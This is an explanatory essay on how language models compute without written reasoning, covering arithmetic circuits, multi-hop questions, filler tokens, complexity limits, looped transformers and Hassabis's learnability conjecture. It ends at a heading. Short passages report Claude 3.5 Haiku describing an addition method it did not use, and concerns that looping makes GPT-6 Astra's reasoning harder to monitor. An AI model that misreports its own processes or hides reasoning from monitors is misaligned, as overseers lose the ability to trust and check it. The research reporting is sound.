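A single angle would make some wrong answers hard to rule out, so the network uses five, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees. With the first angle alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, which scores 1. Its scores with the other four are about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer gets about 1.4 in total and the correct one gets 5.

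Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies, which correspond to these angles, from the network's calculation. Without the five frequencies, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they kept those five and removed the others, it did slightly better than before. This evidence is unusually strong because the account explains almost everything the network does. Each step follows a rule that a mathematician can check, so the calculation is a derivation, even though nobody programmed the method.

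Similar networks can learn to multiply on a clock face. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that they turn multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (since 27 is three full turns plus 6). The network can therefore multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5.

Even in these tiny networks trained on one task, the method a network learns depends on the details of training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different settings produced different circuits for the same sums.

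Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found two routes running in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method always works if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

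The model uses the same table entry for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, it had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal came out. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned a reusable component, and hadn't just stored the answers to common sums.

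When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method correctly gives 95, but their map showed that the model had not used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to add through a separate process.

### Rules of thumb

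Other models seem to do arithmetic with many rough rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. This model treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it can produce the answer to 226 − 68 in a single pass.

The researchers found that about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct arithmetic. They could match 91% of these units to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, for example, and others when the first number is even. Each active unit makes certain answers slightly more likely. No single unit produces the answer, and no later step checks it. As a simplified example, suppose one unit makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another even results, and a third results ending in 8. These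 three leave 158, 168 and 178 tied, and units with different ranges break the tie.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. The model could often still answer because other rules supported the same number.

Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. A system of rough votes can fail in this way, whereas the rotation method has no such weak spots.

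The rules also developed differently from the clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its examples and later generalised with an exact method. Nikankin and colleagues found that one language model built up its rules gradually during training, with no sign of another method before or after. They caution that people chose the categories of rules, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

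Newer models are much more reliable at arithmetic. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 100% on an arithmetic test without written reasoning. Either a larger and better-tuned set of rules or an exact algorithm could explain this, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Questions with several links

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of a commercial model such as Astra, so they have to infer its hidden steps from its answers. Multi-hop questions are useful for this because the model needs the answer to each part to work out the next. A typical two-hop question is "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?"

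A correct answer can come from a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model may have seen mentioned with the actress many times. The model could also guess the United States because it is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

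Invented facts make the test stricter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on such facts. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This shows that they can take hidden steps, but that knowing two facts isn't always enough to connect them.

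Models have since improved on questions about real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani asked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 questions, most of them multi-hop. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. He made up many of the questions himself and withheld the answers so that future models wouldn't learn them.

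One question started from a city. The model had to find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the city harder to identify, one link at a time.

| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last national capital downstream on a named river | 70% | 0% | 50 |
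| The same, but with the river described as the longest one through a named town | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with the town described as a famous physicist's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's success rate fell most at the last link. Of the runs that would have succeeded if Astra had been given the town's name, only about a third (20/62) still succeeded when it had to work the name out. The physicist's birthplace is well known, so Astra probably didn't fail for lack of knowledge. It seems more likely that it had trouble fitting another step into the same pass, as one would expect if it was working through the links in order.

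The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, and the 20% figure represents only four correct answers. Repeating a question also shows how reliably a model answers that wording, not how well it does on similar questions. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped some links, though he thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions.

He estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. He suspects that Astra's looped design, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once per token, gives it more chances to retrieve a fact. But both models failed every time on a puzzle in which they had to learn a code from one example and use it to decode a longer message.

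The type of link matters as well as the number of links. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra made no mistakes in a separate lookup test with up to ten hops.

### Extra tokens without extra steps

A model can also benefit from text that contains no reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt gave models a maths problem followed by unrelated filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and required an immediate answer. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on 907 mostly easy competition problems. Three hundred words of dummy Latin text worked equally well, as did repeating the problem five times.

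Filler tokens can help because a transformer runs its layers at every token, and the final position can use what the network computed at earlier positions. More tokens therefore let it do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers between the problem and the answer, so they can't replace writing down a result and building on it. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it solved about 91% of the same problems.

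| Model, on generated arithmetic problems | No filler | Counting to 100 | No repeats | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 15.8% | 14.2% |

Filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, although repeating the problem helped it, and GPT-4.1 gained from neither. Greenblatt points out that the extra tokens may help only with arithmetic, which most of the competition problems also involve. The results show that some models can do useful hidden work while they process irrelevant text, but not what that work is.

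Models can now solve much harder problems without written reasoning than they could a year ago. Astra gets 77% right on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 39% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Counting to 500 before answering raised Astra's score by 12 points, but on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, counting to ten lowered its score by 14 points.

### How far ahead language models plan

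Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it writes one token at a time, can plan how a line of poetry will end before starting it. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

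The researchers then activated features for an unrelated word, either "rabbit" or "green", at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time and usually changed the rest of the line to fit. They found signs of a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some plans.

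*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning a word only if the model represents the word internally and that representation causes the model to write it. A probe's ability to predict the word isn't enough evidence. By this standard, larger models in the Qwen 3 family plan more than smaller ones. The ability to aim for a word grows faster with model size than the ability to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

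Planning a rhyme is different from working out the answer to a long problem in advance. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models already represent the final answer while they are still writing out their reasoning. They trained probes on two Qwen models across 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model had to decide whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The model wrote out a running count, and the researchers tested whether the probe could predict the final answer after each digit.

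Until the model counted the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%, no better than chance. Immediately afterwards, the probability rose to 94% for one model and 97% for the other. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, but in this task both models seem to have relied on their written counts to reach the answer rather than working it out earlier.

By contrast, for questions that depend mainly on knowledge or common sense, the probe could often detect a rough leaning towards the correct answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. But this early signal was less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a vague "gist" rather than the outcome of a plan. Of the results in these experiments, this one most resembles a hunch that precedes the reasoning.

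A probe can miss information that a network stores in a form the probe can't read, so these results don't rule out every hidden plan. Training also affects how many hidden steps a model can take. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested models that had to discover a multi-step plan within one pass. Every training problem needed the same number of steps, and partial success earned no reward. These models found deeper plans than earlier research had suggested was possible. In another experiment, small models that had practised on both shorter and longer problems did far better and could look at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly.

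## Problems that require many steps in sequence

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence in one forward pass. If it has 100 layers and each can do at most five operations in sequence, no result of that pass can depend on a chain of more than 500 operations. A wider network can do more operations in parallel, but the maximum length of the chain stays the same. This is a problem only when steps need the results of earlier steps.

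### Circuits and three classes of problems

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, describe this limit with circuits. A circuit consists of gates whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. They ask how size and depth must grow as the input gets longer.

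| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | The depth is the same for every input length. Gates, including majority gates, can take any number of inputs. | Multiplying two numbers, or sorting a list |
| NC¹ | The depth grows with the logarithm of the length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. Each gate takes at most two inputs. | Following a long series of shuffles of five objects |
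| P | An ordinary computer can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as n² or n³. | Working out whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if-then rules |

In TC⁰ and NC¹, the number of gates must also stay below some fixed power of the input's length. Without this limit, two or three layers could solve any problem, because the circuit could have a separate gate for every possible input. But the number of possible inputs doubles with each extra bit, so such a circuit soon becomes too large to build.

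Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is also in P. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P.

A transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. To prove this, researchers build a shallow circuit for each part of a layer and stack the circuits. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over the whole input. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the stack is also fixed. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, as real networks do. TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting, so some problems that look laborious to a person need very little depth.

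### Five cups and 1,000 swaps

A performer hides a ball under one of five cups in a row and then makes 1,000 swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. The obvious way to find the ball from the list of swaps is to track its position through each swap in order, which takes 1,000 steps.

Another method needs far fewer steps in sequence. Suppose the ball starts in position 1 and the first four swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 1 with 5. Following the ball one swap at a time takes it from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4, where it stays because the fourth swap doesn't touch it. Alternatively, one person can combine the first two swaps into a single rule that moves the cup in position 1 to 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2. At the same time, a second person can combine the third and fourth swaps into a rule that moves 3 to 4, 4 to 3, 1 to 5, and 5 to 1. Applying the two rules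 in order sends the ball from 1 to 3 to 4. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, but the second person has to work out where every cup would go without knowing which one holds the ball.

With 1,000 swaps, the first round of pairing leaves 500 rules, the second leaves 250, and the tenth leaves one. Merging all the swaps still takes 999 combinations, but up to 500 of them happen at once. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, which is why the problem is in NC¹.

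For two cups, a fixed number of rounds would be enough for any number of swaps. The cups end up exchanged if the number of swaps is odd, and a shallow circuit with majority gates can count the swaps. With more cups, the order of the swaps matters. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, moves the first cup to position 3, while reversing the order moves it to position 2.

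David Barrington proved in 1986 that following shuffles of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains what this means for transformers. A network of fixed depth can follow the objects through every number of swaps only if circuits of fixed depth can solve every problem in NC¹, which would make TC⁰ equal to NC¹. Following a chess game from a list of moves, or a variable through a computer program, requires a similar kind of tracking.

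### The complexity results of autumn 2026

AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but none of the best-known results decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. That question appears to remain open.

The closest result is a proof that two classes called VP and VNP differ, which Anthropic and OpenAI both published in November. It concerns algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. Anthropic showed that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products from an n × n table, requires more of these gates than any fixed power of n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than circuits of logic gates. The proof therefore doesn't imply even the most similar statement about logic gates, and Fortnow sees no technique in it for separating the ordinary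 classes. OpenAI's proof that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations also applies to algebraic circuits, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

OpenAI had also proved in October that random choices don't help programs with very little memory, a result included in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The classes in that proof all contain NC¹, so the result would hold whether or not NC¹ equals TC⁰.

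The claim that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is widely assumed but unproven, and another October result is a reason for caution about such assumptions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. That hypothesis was a conjecture about how long it takes to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and researchers had derived many other results from it. The refutation concerns running time rather than depth, so it does not directly affect the cups example.

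### What written reasoning adds

A language model can get around the limit on depth by writing down intermediate results, such as the positions of the cups after each swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, which one forward pass can easily handle. For 1,000 swaps the model writes 1,000 lines, so the chain of operations grows with the length of the text.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from writing different numbers of intermediate steps before it answers.

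| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any problem that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A few written steps hardly help because the model can produce so few different texts. For an input of length n = 1,000, log n steps is about 10 steps. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible texts. Xu and Sato (2025) point out in *To CoT or To Loop* that a circuit can check all of these in parallel without extra depth. With 1,000 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, far too many to check.

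To prove the result in the last row of the table, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. The transformer finds the current symbol by adding up the moves so far to get the machine's position, then looking up what the machine last wrote there. With enough written steps, a transformer can therefore run any efficient program, including one that works out what follows from a list of if-then rules.

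The proof uses a slightly modified transformer and shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model so many times would usually be impractical.

Huang and colleagues filled part of this gap for a very small, one-layer transformer. They proved that ordinary training can teach it to solve problems like the cups by writing out the steps. How far the skill extends to longer problems depends on the kind of problem. After training on short sequences of turns of a six-position dial, the network could follow much longer ones. With shuffles of five objects, it could handle only sequences up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

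Only one turn takes the dial from a given position to another, while many shuffles take a ball from position 2 to position 4. Having many possible shuffles makes it harder for the network to focus on the one instruction it needs next. Huang and colleagues got around this by repeatedly training the network on its own written solutions, and each round doubled the length of problem it could handle.

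### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs through the same layers more than once per token, so it can do more steps in sequence without writing more tokens. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs through its 22 layers twice, making its computation 44 layers deep. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but needs half as many layer weights. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs through 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. AlphaFold 2's recycling works on the same principle.

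Looping seems to help models reason more than it helps them remember. In one set of experiments that Raschka describes, it hardly changed how much information a model could memorise, but it improved the model's answers to multi-step maths problems. In another, a model's score on a common-sense test rose little after about eight loops, while its maths and programming scores kept rising.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compared looping with written reasoning. They describe a problem as a diagram of small calculations, with arrows from each one to those that need its result. A model that reasons in writing can work through the calculations one at a time, so the number of written steps it needs grows with the size of the diagram. In each loop, a looped model can do every calculation whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops grows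 only with the diagram's depth. For 1,000 swaps of the cups, ten loops are enough in principle, one for each round of pairing, while ten written steps would be far too few.

Xu and Sato also trained small models of both kinds on four tasks. The table shows the models' accuracy with different numbers of loops or written steps.

| Task | 2 loops | 6 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
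|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Deciding whether a path links two points | 80.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 43.7% | 99.5% | 47.3% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another | 57.3% | 86.2% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The shuffling results fit the theory closely. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 0.8% of the time. The looped model did no better than that with two or four loops, but with six it got every answer right. Combining 64 shuffles in pairs also takes six rounds (2⁶ = 64), so the model may have learned to do this, though its accuracy alone doesn't prove it.

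A loop takes more computation than a written step because it processes the whole input again, while a written step processes only one new token. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take similar amounts of time because current hardware is often partly idle when it produces one token at a time.

Written reasoning has an advantage when the best method relies on chance. Suppose we want to count the settings of 40 switches that meet at least one of several conditions. There are about 1.1 trillion settings, too many to check, but if 300 out of 1,000 random settings qualify, the total is probably around 330 billion. A model that reasons in writing picks its tokens partly at random, so it can try random settings, write down the results and build on them. Xu and Sato define a looped model as one that makes no random choices until it outputs a token. They proved that written reasoning can solve some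 approximate counting problems that looping can't, assuming that no equally good method exists without random choices. OpenAI's October result about randomness doesn't settle that assumption, because it covers only programs with very little memory.

In these theorems, looped models can solve problems outside TC⁰ only because the number of loops grows with the input. A model that always loops twice, like Nanbeige, is equivalent to a deeper network of fixed depth, so a single pass through it can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

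A model can also combine looping with written steps. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a model that does L steps of a computation inside the loop for every token it writes. When L is 10, a computation that would otherwise take 1,000 written steps takes 100, and the text shows only every tenth step. The proof assumes that the input is already laid out in the model's memory in a particular way.

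If real models worked like this, the length of their written reasoning wouldn't show how many steps they had taken. Zhou and Lu present this as a conjecture, with no experiments to support it. They also suspect that the hidden steps would be hard to learn, because training to predict text checks only the tokens the model writes.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is looped

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news outlet The Information reported, based on inside information, that the model uses a looped design. Raschka points out that OpenAI has not confirmed this. Subramani's explanation of Astra's success on questions that require several linked steps depends on the report being right.

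OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to what he called "confused reporting" by saying that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He didn't say whether any of that depth comes from loops. Astra could run through some of its layers twice or simply have more layers.

Raschka thinks it "highly likely" that Astra has some form of looping. Raschka infers this from the method's success in published research and its fit with both the news report and Pachocki's statement, but thinks better training and data explain most of Astra's improvement.

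If Pachocki's figure refers to the depth behind each token, Astra can do at most about twice as many operations in sequence per token as GPT-4. How much this helps depends on the network's method. If a network's depth doubled from 10 layers to 20, it could follow 20 swaps of the cups instead of 10 by handling one swap per layer, or about a million instead of about 1,000 by combining swaps in pairs.

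The report also raised concerns that looping might hide Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's documentation says Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mainly because it is shorter and less informative. Pachocki agrees that monitoring is getting harder but attributes this to causes other than changes in design. Shorter reasoning isn't evidence of looping either, since a more capable model makes fewer false starts. Raschka notes, for example, that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance.

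### How many steps models carried out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many simple steps language models could carry out without a mistake. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The model then got a series of words from the list and had to look up their numbers and keep a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own.

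| Model | Steps in a single response |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | Failed at two |
| DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons in writing | 200 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 432 |
| GPT-5, with written reasoning | More than 1,000 |

The study dates from September 2025, and later models probably far exceed these numbers. GPT-6 Astra answered every lookup of up to ten hops correctly without written reasoning, which supports this, though lookups are a different task.

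The theorems about limited depth don't explain DeepSeek-V3's failure. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, because their order doesn't matter and a shallow circuit can add them all at once. A network with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for two lookups and a sum, so DeepSeek-V3 must have lacked a reliable method for doing them in one pass. Writing out the steps let the related model R1 solve the problem with operations it could already do well.

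Models also made mistakes when given only one step at a time. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave smaller open models one word per turn and asked for the new total straight away. Almost all the models got the first turn right every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting H steps right is p^H. This falls to one half at

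H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement that would be barely noticeable on a test of single questions therefore lets the model complete a chain ten times as long with the same reliability.

The real models did worse than this formula predicts, because their accuracy fell as they went along. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones and found that the more earlier errors there were, the more new errors the models made. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models trained to reason in writing weren't affected by earlier mistakes. A long derivation therefore needs reliable steps as well as enough of them.

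### Where the limit on depth doesn't apply

The theorems about fixed depth apply to networks that have to be right on every input, however long. A network can avoid the limit if its inputs are short enough, if most of them are easy, or if a rough answer will do. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting such results to the behaviour of real, trained models is a central challenge for the field.

Length matters most in the cup-swapping problem. A 100-layer network that combined swaps in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on, with one round per layer, could follow about 10³⁰ swaps, far more than anyone would give it. If a large model can't follow 50 swaps in one pass, the cause is its training, since it has enough layers.

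The limit on depth matters more in practice for problems such as the if-then rules. Each rule may need the results of several others, and researchers know of no method that shortens every long chain of rules the way pairing shortens a series of swaps. A network with 100 layers could therefore run out of layers on a chain of a few thousand rules, while a model that writes down each new conclusion could continue.

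Typical lists of cup instructions can't be much easier than the worst ones, so a network can't do well on most lists without a general method. In some other problems it can, because only rare cases are hard. Suppose each instruction can rearrange all five cups at once. Someone could take any list, add a random rearrangement after each instruction and undo it before the next, then merge each instruction with the additions on either side of it. The new list would look completely random, but the additions would cancel out, apart from the last one, which is easy to undo. A network that got most random lists right could therefore solve any list by using this trick a few times.

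Deciding whether a path links two points may be easier in typical cases. Xu and Sato's looped model got 81% of these questions right with only two loops. It may have used cues such as the number of connections, or one answer may have been more common.

Approximate answers help in chess and protein structure prediction. A chess network can choose a good move without knowing exactly how the game will end, and AlphaFold's prediction is useful even if every atom is slightly out of place. Whether natural problems tend to allow such shortcuts depends on how nature works as well as on the network.

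## Whether natural problems have shortcuts a machine can learn

AlphaFold and AlphaGo find good answers among far more possibilities than any computer could check. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis generalized from these systems in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), where he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently find and model every pattern that exists in nature or that nature produces. "Classical" means that it runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one. "Efficiently" means in a feasible number of steps, as for problems in the class P.

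Hassabis explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. It has four parts:

1. Natural things have survived some process that removed the unfit or unstable. Evolution did this to proteins, and weathering did it to mountains. Hassabis calls it "survival of the stablest".
2. Things with such a history have structure and aren't random.
3. A neural network can learn that structure.
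4. The learned model narrows the search so much that finding an answer becomes efficient.

He admits he meant the conjecture to be a little provocative, and he has no proof. A later version, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), is more cautious. There he says that a large amount of computation in advance seems to let a network answer some very complex questions "approximately optimally", and that "maybe" most natural systems can be learned.

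### Why proteins fold quickly although folding is hard

Computer scientists often study protein folding in a simplified form called the HP model. Each residue is either H, which repels water, or P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with one residue per point and each residue next to the one before it. A fold's score is the number of pairs of H residues that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain, and the problem is to find the fold with the highest score. The chain HPPH has five possible shapes on a flat grid, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. Only the square brings the two H residues together, so it has the highest score, which is 1. A chain of 100 residues has more than 10⁴¹ shapes.

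In 1998, two teams proved that this problem is NP-hard, one for a flat grid and the other for a three-dimensional grid. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most researchers, including Hassabis, think is impossible.

Real proteins still fold within milliseconds, which is possible because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The proofs show how to turn any puzzle in NP into a chain whose best fold reveals the puzzle's solution, so a method that folded every chain quickly would also solve every puzzle quickly. But cells don't use most of those chains. A protein that took years to fold would be useless, and natural selection would remove it. The proteins in databases are therefore an unusually easy sample, and AlphaFold learned from them and mostly predicts the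 shapes of proteins like them.

Physical folding can't avoid the worst case either. A protein chain that encoded a very hard puzzle would probably get stuck in a shape that wasn't its most stable. This happens even with some natural proteins. Serpins, which block certain enzymes, stay in a less stable shape until they catch their target, then change to a more stable one. A perfect search for the lowest energy would therefore give the wrong shape for a serpin that hasn't yet caught an enzyme.

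Proteins are therefore a good example of selection making a hard problem easier. Predictions are much worse where evolution has had less time to leave a record, as with an antibody and the virus it attaches to.

Hassabis suggests that discussions of hard problems usually leave out computation done in advance. Complexity theorists can include it by allowing a program unlimited preparation, as long as the result fits in a table of reasonable size for each length of input. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if this were enough to solve NP-hard problems efficiently, an infinite series of classes that most researchers believe to be distinct would collapse into a few. More training is therefore unlikely to make the worst cases easy, so the conjecture has to rely on natural cases being easier.

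### Structure that a learner can't find

A pattern can have a simple source and still be impossible to learn in practice. A modern cipher uses a short key, often 128 or 256 bits, to produce a long stream of bits that looks random. The key and a short program determine the whole stream. But the cipher is secure only if nobody without the key can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, in any feasible amount of time. If secure ciphers exist, no efficient learning algorithm can find the pattern in their output, no matter how many examples it gets.

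In the interview, Hassabis said the conjecture may not hold for man-made or abstract problems, such as factoring a large number. If there is no pattern to learn, the only options are brute force or perhaps a quantum computer.

This exemption is reasonable, but it makes the conjecture narrower than its wording suggests. People and their computers are part of nature, so an encrypted message is literally a pattern generated in nature. The exemption also risks making the conjecture circular, because a defender could say that any system that turned out to be unlearnable must have lacked the right kind of structure. The conjecture is testable only if there is a way to identify in advance which systems it covers.

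Hassabis uses a stricter test to choose projects. He looks for a huge space of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. The conjecture itself includes no requirement for data. AlphaFold had about 150,000 known structures to learn from, which he describes as "just about enough".

### Chaos and processes without shortcuts

A chaotic system follows exact laws, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) gives the example of billiard balls on a perfect table. Suppose an error in the angle of a shot grows tenfold with each collision. A starting error ε becomes ε × 10ⁿ after n collisions, so prediction fails after about

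n = log₁₀(1/ε)

collisions. A starting error of one in a million allows six collisions, and measuring a million times more precisely allows only six more. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of people standing near the table is enough to make the balls' paths uncertain after six or seven.

Hassabis accepts that chaotic systems could be difficult to model. He could reply that simulation fails on them too, and that many useful questions don't depend on the exact path a system takes. We can easily calculate a gas's pressure from its temperature and density, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. A learned model might likewise predict the probability of each outcome.

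The physicist Stephen Wolfram describes a different obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility: some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which operates on a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. If the first row has a single black cell, and black is written as 1 and white as 0, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues in a way that looks random.

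Hassabis places systems like this "right on the boundary" of his conjecture, but points out that a computer can simulate them. Simulation takes little computation here, since the first 1,000 rows need only about a million cell updates. However, a program that works out every row is carrying out a derivation and has learned no shortcut. If simulation counts as modelling, the conjecture has much less bearing on intuition.

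The program also needs the rule. Someone who can see whole rows could soon work it out, because there are only eight combinations of three cells, but working it out from the middle column alone is much like breaking a cipher.

Wolfram's view leaves plenty of room for learning. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features simple enough to predict without following every step. Brains use these pockets to get by in the world. Wolfram and Hassabis both expect shortcuts, but how many of the things people want to know have one remains an open question. *The Structure of Opacity* argues that often the only way to tell whether a problem has a shortcut is to look for one, because the relevant theorems cover processes in general and rarely settle a particular case.

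### Forecasting the weather

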